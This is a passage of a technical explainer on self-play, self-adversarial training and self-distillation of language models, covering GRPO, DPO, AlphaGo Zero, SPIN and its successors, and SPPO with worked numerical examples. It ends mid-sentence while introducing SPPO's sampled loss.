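# Self-play and self-adversarial training of language models, and how they relate to self-distillation

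## How a model can be its own opponent, critic or teacher

In self-play, a machine-learning model trains against a copy or an earlier version of itself, or on tasks that such a version sets. Self-play began with game-playing programs, and researchers now apply it to large language models. Self-adversarial training is the branch of self-play in which one copy of the model earns reward for exposing another copy's errors, deceiving it, or being distinguishable from it. Self-distillation, which grew out of methods for compressing neural networks, trains a model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself.

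These methods all appeal for much the same reason: human-written examples are expensive, and a model can generate its own text for little money. But a copy of a model starts with only what the original has, so any improvement has to come from something else: a rule, a program that checks answers, a hint, a stock of human writing, or extra computation. Understanding one of these methods largely means finding where that added ingredient enters the training.

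### How language models learn

A language model takes a prompt *x* and assigns a probability to every possible response *y*. It builds the response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, so the probability of the whole is a product. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write it as

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

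where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.45. Putting the same question to the model twice draws two samples from this distribution, and one may be right and the other wrong. Many of the methods for training a model on its own output depend on that variation.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good responses, usually written by people, and raises their probability by minimizing −log *p*(*y*|*x*). For the two-token answer, this loss is 0.80, and it falls to 0.11 if training raises the answer's probability to 0.9. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the training data, so the method trains the model only to imitate that data.

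In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of learning from a demonstration. A reward function scores the response with a single number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model being trained has just produced.

The score still has to become an instruction to push a response's probability up or down by some amount. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparison. The model answers one question several times (64 times in the original experiments), and each answer receives an advantage:

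$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model answers four times, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the first, while GRPO uses the group average. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, notes that GRPO often runs with far more responses per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternative loss functions, adds that GRPO's objective can favor longer and longer responses, a bias that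 a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. A system that writes its own tasks therefore has to produce tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

A reward can also pull a model a long way from sensible text. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, which is often the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The measure of distance is the KL divergence:

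$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If *P* gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and *Q* gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. With *P* and *Q* swapped it is 0.51, so the order matters.

People often find it easier to say which of two poems or pieces of advice is better than to score each with a number. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r* and that the chance of preferring *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub> is σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance. Developers used to fit a separate reward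 model to the pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine these two steps.

Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best model under a reward with a KL penalty of strength β has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled by a factor *Z*(*x*) so that the total is 1. Solving for the reward gives

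$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

*Z* is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the model and its reference:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

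At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the other's, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. The formula is the same no matter who or what chose the preferred response. SPIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a closely related loss, with a human-written answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the other.

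### Distillation and self-distillation

Distillation conveys much more information per response than a preference pair, which gives one choice, or a reward, which gives one number. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the word for training a small network, the student, on the full output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. For example, given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the classifier generalizes that a label alone doesn't include.

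On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the data used to train the smaller network. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

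A language model's teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token at each position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard identity that the student's cross-entropy loss equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence from teacher to student. Training cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimizing the cross-entropy also minimizes the divergence. If the student cannot match its teacher exactly, what it learns depends on the direction of the divergence. Forward KL, with the teacher first, pushes the student to cover all outputs to which the teacher assigns substantial probability. Reverse KL penalizes the student for outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, and the student can end up producing only one of several good answers.

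The teacher need not be larger than the student. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, starting from new random initializations, to both predict the correct labels and match the teacher's outputs. The students outperformed their teachers on image classification and language modeling, and a student could then teach another generation, though the gains shrank. This form of self-distillation used information from outside the model, since the first teacher and its students were all trained on correct labels.

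Later generations may not add much. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that, on a standard image benchmark, averaging the predictions of several born-again generations worked less well than averaging those of networks trained independently from scratch. This may be because networks trained on one another's predictions share more of their mistakes.

### Self-play in games

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it in eight to ten hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features of a position, and had to work out how much each feature mattered. In one version, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula during a game, while Beta kept its formula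 fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula; if Alpha lost too often, the program drastically changed Alpha's formula. Training a learner against a frozen earlier version of itself is still common.

TD-Gammon replaced the hand-built formula with a neural network. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how one network, starting from random weights, chose the moves for both sides. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After each move, training moved the network's estimate of the outcome toward its next estimate, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. Given only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games roughly matched an earlier program that had learned from expert games. With hand-designed features, and in later versions more training and a shallow search, the program came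 within a point of a former world champion over 40 games.

AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, brought self-play and distillation together. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a single network that looks at a Go position and outputs move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of who will win. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and counts how often the search tried each move. The counts become a second set of probabilities, **π**, usually much better than the first. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance and the search then spends half its simulations on it. The training target for that move is now about 50%. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner *z*, and the network trains on

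$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The last term only keeps the weights small. The middle term is the cross-entropy of distillation, with the program's own search as the teacher. As in self-distillation, a stronger version of the player produces probabilities and a weaker version learns to reproduce them. The improved network then guides a better search. This is not strictly self-distillation, because the targets are search counts and not another network's outputs.

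Search raised the final network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means winning about 75% of games. The gain came from computation and from the rules of Go, which determine the position each move leads to. Search evaluated positions largely by the network's own estimates, so it would not have been a safe teacher without the term with *z*, which tied those estimates to the real results of games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, an earlier and smaller version won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted expert moves more accurately than this version but played worse.

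Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the same loop for the board game Hex and called it Expert Iteration. To test whether the full probabilities matter, they trained one network on only the move the search chose and another on how the search divided its effort among all the moves. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. They also note that in each round, the network can improve only as far as the search outperforms it.

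Beating an earlier copy does not always mean improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat its last version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning each time without getting any better at the game. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and several methods for language models also use zero-sum games.

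### What the second copy does

Two copies of a language model can have different weights, as when the current model plays against an earlier version of itself. They can also have the same weights but different prompts, so that one copy (the proposer) writes a mathematics problem and the other (the solver) answers it. Or one copy can receive extra information, called privileged context, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed program. This changes the copy's next-token probabilities without changing its weights, and the copy is called a self-teacher. SDPO, for example, gives the self-teacher feedback on an attempt and trains the student, which does not receive the feedback, toward the self-teacher's probabilities.

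These differences can occur in any combination. In the methods that Song and Zheng compare, every self-teacher is given information that the student is not. Some self-teachers keep the model's initial weights, and others use a moving average of the student's weights.

The second copy's role determines what the first can learn from it. An opponent gives the first copy something to compete against, and a proposer gives it questions, but both setups still need a way to decide who won or whether an answer is correct. A critic judges a response, often by scoring it or choosing between two responses. A self-teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the response, including tokens the student did not choose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 500-token response, that is 50 million numbers, where a critic might give one. How useful those numbers are depends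 on the information the teacher used to produce them.

### No rule for the winner

Tesauro wrote that board games are a good testing ground because they have a clear measure of performance and a computer can easily simulate the rules that decide when a game is over and who has won. Samuel's program and AlphaGo Zero relied on the same properties. Even if two copies of a program both play terribly, the rules determine the result independently of either copy's judgment.

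When two copies of a language model explain a treaty or comfort a grieving friend, no fixed rule determines which did better. Chen and colleagues call finding a good reward function the primary challenge of reinforcement learning for language models. The usual solution, a reward model trained on preferences, brings back the expensive human judgments that self-play was supposed to avoid. Some designers instead use human answers as a fixed standard. Others use only tasks that can be checked by a verifier, a program outside the model such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, which yields a grounded reward. The rest use an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own outputs alone. For example, a copy of the model may act as judge, or the answer that appears in most samples may become a pseudo-label, which is treated as correct.

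An intrinsic reward can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer seven times and the right answer three times. With the majority answer as the pseudo-label, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.65 and each right one −1.53. Training then makes the mistake more common, so the samples agree more often and the average reward goes up.

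## SPIN: telling human answers from the model's own

When no rule or program can decide which of two answers is better, a developer can treat a set of existing answers as the standard and train the model to match it. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) does this with the prompts and answers used for supervised fine-tuning, which most developers already have. An old version of the model answers the prompts, and a new version learns to favor the dataset's answers over the old version's. The new version then replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

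SPIN starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same data, because its answers still differ from the ones it trained on. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about not having current data and then names buses. The fine-tuned model replied that 55% drive, 23% take public transportation, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, the model gave no percentages and opened with a disclaimer much like the dataset's.

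### One loss from two players

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game. The main player is a function *f*(*x*, *y*) that should score the dataset's answer *y* above the old model's answer *y*′. The opponent is a language model trained to write answers that the main player scores highly.

The main player could simply maximize the average gap *f*(*x*, *y*) − *f*(*x*, *y*′), but then nothing would stop the scores from growing forever. The researchers therefore pass the gap through the logistic loss ℓ(*t*) = log(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>), which flattens out toward zero as the gap grows:

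$$f_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big].$$

The opponent maximizes its expected score, minus a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the old model:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[f_{\text{new}}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}).$$

This is the same problem that DPO starts from, maximizing a reward with a KL penalty, and it has the same solution, in which *p* is proportional to *p*<sub>old</sub> exp(*f*<sub>new</sub>/λ).

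There is a catch. For an arbitrary *f*, that solution may be a distribution that no setting of the model's weights can produce. So the researchers allow only scores that do correspond to some setting of the weights. Solving for *f* gives

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

apart from a term that cancels in the difference, as it does in DPO. Now each candidate score comes with its own set of weights, and the weights behind the best score are also the opponent's best reply. A single minimization trains both players:

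$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, although there is no separate reward model. An answer's reward is positive if the new model gives it a higher probability than the old model did, and negative if lower. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the dataset's answer by 2 and lowered that of the old model's answer by 1. The first answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the second about 0.37 times as likely. Their rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. Self-distillation uses a similar ratio for a different purpose.

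With the logistic loss, SPIN's objective is DPO's formula with the old model as the reference. SPIN assumes that the dataset's answer is better than the model's own, so it doesn't need a person or a judge model to compare two responses, as DPO does. It also replaces both the reference and the rejected answers in every round, while DPO normally runs once against a fixed reference.

### Where the training stops

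Chen and colleagues prove that when the old model's distribution equals that of the data, its weights already minimize the loss, so training does not change them. They also prove that if the distributions differ, other weights achieve a lower loss for a suitable λ. Both results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the data's distribution exactly.

The first half relies on symmetry. If *y* and *y*′ come from the same distribution, any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order. A weight change that gives a pair a margin of +1 gives the reversed pair a margin of −1. The losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81, higher than the 0.69 from leaving the weights unchanged. Because the logistic loss is convex, any nonzero margin raises the average loss in the same way.

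The second half of the proof compares the old weights with weights that reproduce the data. As λ rises from zero, the loss of the data-matching weights starts to fall from 0.69, at a rate of half the sum of the two KL divergences (one in each direction) between the data distribution and the old model's. That sum is positive whenever the distributions differ, so the data-matching weights have a lower loss than the old ones when λ is small enough.

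A further theorem describes how far each round goes. If training finds the exact minimum of the logistic loss, and the model can represent the result, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the new model matches the data after one round. Larger values of λ give smaller steps. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that appear in the data in a 60:40 ratio, and the old model gives each a probability of 50%. With λ = 5, the new model gives the first answer a probability of 52%. With λ = 0.1, it gives that answer 98%, far above the target of 60%, and a second exact round would reduce the probability to almost zero.

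Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and raised it to 5 for the last, when the model was close to convergence. The early rounds probably avoided these wild swings only because training took small steps and stopped after two passes over the data, well short of the exact minimum. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the model's KL divergence from the data shrinks in every round, but the proof requires λ to be at least 1. The theory identifies the point at which SPIN should stop changing, but it doesn't guarantee that SPIN reaches that point with the settings people use.

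SPIN therefore aims no higher than supervised fine-tuning, but it trains the model differently. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of answers outside the dataset only because probabilities must add up to 1. SPIN samples answers from the current model and lowers their probability directly. These samples add no facts about Southampton, but they show where the model still differs from its data.

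### GANs and Self-Adversarial Learning

The game resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network (the generator) produces samples and another (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real data. In SPIN, the old model is the generator and the new one is the discriminator. A GAN trains two separate networks, but in SPIN the trained discriminator can serve as the generator in the next round, because the new model's score is built from its own probabilities.

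GANs worked well for images but poorly for text. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, give two reasons. The discriminator learns faster than the generator and soon recognizes almost every generated sample as fake, so the generator rarely gets a reward. The generator also tends to learn only a few patterns from the real text and repeat them.

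Self-Adversarial Learning rewards the generator for beating its own earlier samples, a standard that starts low and rises as the generator improves. The discriminator reads two sentences and gives the probabilities that the first is better, worse or indistinguishable in quality. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with a positive weight for better, a negative weight for worse and zero for indistinguishable. If the weights were +1 and −1, and the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the reward would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

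The discriminator still learns what counts as good from real text. Its training pairs label every real sentence as better than every generated one, and two real or two generated sentences as tied. Those labels alone would teach it that all generated sentences are equally bad, so Zhou and colleagues added pairs in which sentences from late in the generator's initial training are labeled better than sentences from early on. They also compared the generator's output with earlier samples from a buffer covering many recent training steps, because comparing it only with the generator's latest version made training unstable.

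The experiments on Self-Adversarial Learning used small recurrent networks. In one test, a fixed network generated the "real" sentences, so the same network could measure how plausible the generator's sentences were. On 20-token sentences, the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 7.71 for Self-Adversarial Learning, 8.63 for SeqGAN, an earlier text GAN, and 9.05 for ordinary likelihood training. Ordinary training did best on the diversity measure, scoring 5.96 against 6.58 for Self-Adversarial Learning.

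Like SPIN, this game is at equilibrium when the generated text matches the real text. The discriminator then labels every pair a tie, and the reward is zero. Zhou and colleagues left open how training would converge to that point. SPIN differs from their design mainly in having no separate discriminator. It also never tests whether the new model's answers beat the old model's, since the comparison is always with the dataset.

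### The results of 2024

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter version of Zephyr-7B that had been fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues. Over four rounds, the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests run by Hugging Face, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and then 0.19. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

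SPIN raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 26.76% to 38.97%, and raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, fell slightly, from 60.92 to 59.99.

Two comparisons suggest that the contrast with the model's own answers caused the improvement. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23. Longer training within the first round never matched the second round's results, so it mattered that the rejected answers came from the newer model. DPO, trained on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, reached 61.31, which SPIN exceeded in its second round. Adding DPO after SPIN raised the average further, to 64.05, so the judged pairs apparently contained information that SPIN could not get from its own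 data.

The "human" answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. Those models therefore supplied the outside information in the training loop, although the paper presents SPIN as a way for a model to improve using only human-annotated data, without feedback from stronger models.

Another of the paper's examples suggests that the model may have learned the style of those answers more easily than their substance. The question was how economic growth in Horsham, England, compared with growth in nearby towns. The dataset's answer is a disclaimer followed by advice on where to look. After three rounds of SPIN, the model also gave the disclaimer, but followed it with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

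### Unstable training and T-SPIN

Later experiments didn't reproduce this steady climb. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIN on a similar model, whose MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round and then fell to 3.29 in the second. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIN on the same Zephyr model as the original paper and used ten tests, some of them harder. Performance peaked in the third round and then slipped.

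| Average score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, six tests (Chen and colleagues) | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| SPIN, ten tests (Wang and colleagues) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, ten tests (Wang and colleagues) | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Wang and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the loss. The first is that its training signal fades as the model's answers become more like the dataset's. If the old model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two log-ratios are equal, and the loss is 0.69 whatever the weights are. Such a pair can't improve the model or keep it from drifting. This doesn't contradict the theorem about where training stops, which concerns averages over all possible pairs of answers. But a real run has a limited number of pairs, and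 as the answers grow more alike, training may depend increasingly on accidental differences between them.

The second weakness is that the hidden reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed, while the model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. Suppose the old model gives the dataset's answer a log-probability of −60 and its own answer −40, and training moves these to −55 and −42. The dataset's answer now has the higher reward because its log-probability rose while the other fell, but the model's own answer is still e<sup>13</sup>, or about 440,000, times as likely. Wang and colleagues found that in nearly half of their samples from SPIN's second round, a higher reward came with a lower log-likelihood.

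Their remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, *y*<sub>0</sub>, which the original model wrote before any self-play. It also removes the old model from the reward, by replacing the KL penalty in the opponent's problem with a bonus for entropy, or spread-out probabilities. The best reply is then proportional to exp(*f*/α), so the score is just α log *p*, and the loss becomes

$$\ell\big(\alpha\log p(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p(y_0\mid x)\big).$$

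The first term favors the dataset's answer over the latest model's, as in SPIN. The second favors the latest model's answer over the original model's, and it still provides a training signal when the first term's signal has become weak. In the experiments, α was 1 and β was 0.1 after the first round. The extra answers add little computation, because the original model generates them only once. Memory use hardly changes, because training no longer needs a reference model.

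T-SPIN's average rose in every round. Without the second term, it ended at 41.79 instead of 43.47. After two rounds with 50,000 dataset answers, T-SPIN scored 42.56, slightly above the 42.01 that supervised fine-tuning reached with all 200,000. SPIN, which also used 50,000 answers, never matched the supervised fine-tuning score.

The second term assumes that the latest model's answers are better than the original's, but no outside check confirms this. If a round of training made the model worse, the term would reward the worse answers.

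### A reward without a limit

Li and colleagues trace the instability to the size of the reward. They treat SPIN as a case of adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics and control in which one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behavior from a learner's, and the learner tries to earn that reward. In its simplest form, the game is

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\psi(r),$$

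where π is the language model and ψ is a penalty that keeps the reward *r* under control. SPIN fits this scheme with the log-ratio as *r*, but it sets no explicit limit on the reward's size. The logistic loss slows its growth without stopping it. At a margin of 3 the loss is 0.049 and at 5 it is 0.007, so widening the margin always pays a little.

A pair that training can separate only by some quirk therefore keeps changing the weights. In a run of SPIN that Li and colleagues measured, the size of the gradient started near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001. They also prove a bound on how far the game can be from equilibrium after *K* rounds. For a version with a linear loss, the bound is proportional to the square of the largest allowed reward, divided by √*K*, so doubling that reward requires 16 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The bound applies to an average of the models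 from all the rounds, but developers use the last one.

The proposed fix is a penalty on the squared reward, averaged over the dataset's answers and the model's. The game then minimizes a form of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, and the best reward is

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)},$$

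which always lies between −1/*c* and 1/*c*. With *c* = 2, an answer with a probability of 60% in the data and 20% under the model gets a reward of 0.25. The resulting method, SPIF, trains the log-ratio toward fixed targets: +1/*c* for the dataset's answers and −1/*c* for the old model's. Overshooting a target raises the loss. Another term penalizes large changes from the previous round. Gradients in SPIF mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

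Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and four tests of knowledge and common sense. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B averaged 63.2 on the four tests at the start, 64.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.8 after three rounds of SPIN and 66.7 after three rounds of SPIF. On all three models, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning's. SPIN did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning in math. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 85.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 86.3% after SPIN and 88.6% after SPIF.

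The large advantage over supervised fine-tuning in the 2024 paper may therefore come partly from its setup, because the model had already trained on those answers and another pass made it worse. More supervised fine-tuning did not always hurt, however. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Zephyr model further on the full dataset, its average score rose from 38.56 to 42.01.

Zeng and colleagues analyze SPIN using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and show that SPIN is a simplified version that skips the separate reward model. When they kept that model and ran reinforcement learning against it on fresh samples, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then 6.60, while SPIN's score fell to 3.29 in the same experiment. Their method needs more memory and more sampling than SPIN.

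### The ceiling, and answers better than the data

None of these repairs changes what the model learns to imitate. Li and colleagues argue that the target limits how much any such method can improve the model, however many times the loop is repeated. Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit for SPIN and suggested getting past it with a target that changes during training. When Li and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the average score leveled off after the third. We would expect this plateau if their argument is right, but also if training had merely run out of useful signal.

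The ceiling applies to the distribution of answers, not directly to test scores. A model can get better at math problems by imitating general conversations, as Zephyr did, if the imitation brings out abilities it already had. But if 70% of the dataset's answers to some kind of question are right, a model that matches the dataset perfectly will also be right 70% of the time.

A model that begins above that level gets worse. If it answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, one exact round of SPIN with λ = 1 brings it down to 70%. The loss uses only a label for where each answer came from and has no term for quality. When the model's answer is right and the dataset's is wrong, training lowers the probability of the right answer and raises that of the wrong one. Li and colleagues note that for many prompts the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse, and that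 the hidden reward can overfit to these misleading pairs.

This problem grows as models improve and their datasets stay the same. Experiments show signs of it, although none isolates the cause. In Wang and colleagues' five rounds of SPIN, Zephyr's score on a test of instruction-following rose from 2.76 to 22.88, while its MMLU score fell from 56.90 to 53.59 and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 28.91 to 26.21. The model was getting better at behaving like an assistant and worse at recalling facts, which would make sense if the UltraChat answers were good examples of assistant behavior but poor sources of facts. Unstable training could also have caused the losses, since T-SPIN raised all three scores with the same data.

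Limiting the reward, as SPIF does, reduces the damage one bad pair can do, but the pair still trains the model in the wrong direction. Correcting the direction requires a judgment of which answer is better, which SPPO gets from a preference model.

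## Competitive games between copies: SPIRAL and SPPO

In SPPO (self-play preference optimization), two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a separate preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer to the other. Each copy's payoff is the estimated probability that its answer is preferred. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, meaning one copy can gain only what the other loses. SPIRAL has the same competitive structure, but its copies play tic-tac-toe, poker and a trading game, and the rules determine the winner.

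### Preferences that run in a circle

DPO and most reward models assume that each response has a single hidden score. Zeng and colleagues point out that such scores assume transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Wu, Sun and colleagues designed SPPO (*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, 2024) for preferences that break this rule. They cite 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed that people's choices can be inconsistent.

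Preferences can form a circle when people weigh several qualities at once. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity, and C, A, B for brevity, and readers tend to prefer whichever answer is better on two of the three. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, say with 80% of the votes each time. No scores can fit this pattern, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pairing. A language model that maximized this score might answer A every time, and it would then lose 80% of its comparisons with a model that always answered C.

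SPPO aims for a Nash equilibrium instead:

$$(\pi^*,\pi^*)=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big],$$

where *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) is the probability that *y* beats *y*′. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time when it meets itself, 80% when it meets B and 20% when it meets C, for an average of 50%. The same is true of B and C, so no opponent can win more than half of the comparisons.

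### The update rule

To approach the equilibrium, SPPO repeatedly makes each response more or less likely according to how well it does against the current model:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big).$$

Here *P*(*y* ≻ π<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*) is the response's average chance of beating a response from the current model, and η sets the step size. The formula solves the optimization problem that DPO starts from, with the win rate as the reward and the current model as the reference.

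Suppose the model now answers A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. The win rates are 50% for A, 38% for B and 62% for C. C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common answer. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 59.8% for A, 17.7% for B and 22.5% for C. Over many rounds, the model keeps cycling through the three answers, as in rock-paper-scissors, although the average probability of each is close to a third.

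Wu and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the average of the models from *T* rounds, but not for the last model. If the model can represent each update exactly and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, the gap between the average and the equilibrium shrinks at the same rate.

In practice, nobody can adjust the probability of every possible response, so SPPO trains on samples. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives a target for how much each response's log-probability should change. The target includes a normalizing term that is hard to compute, and Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

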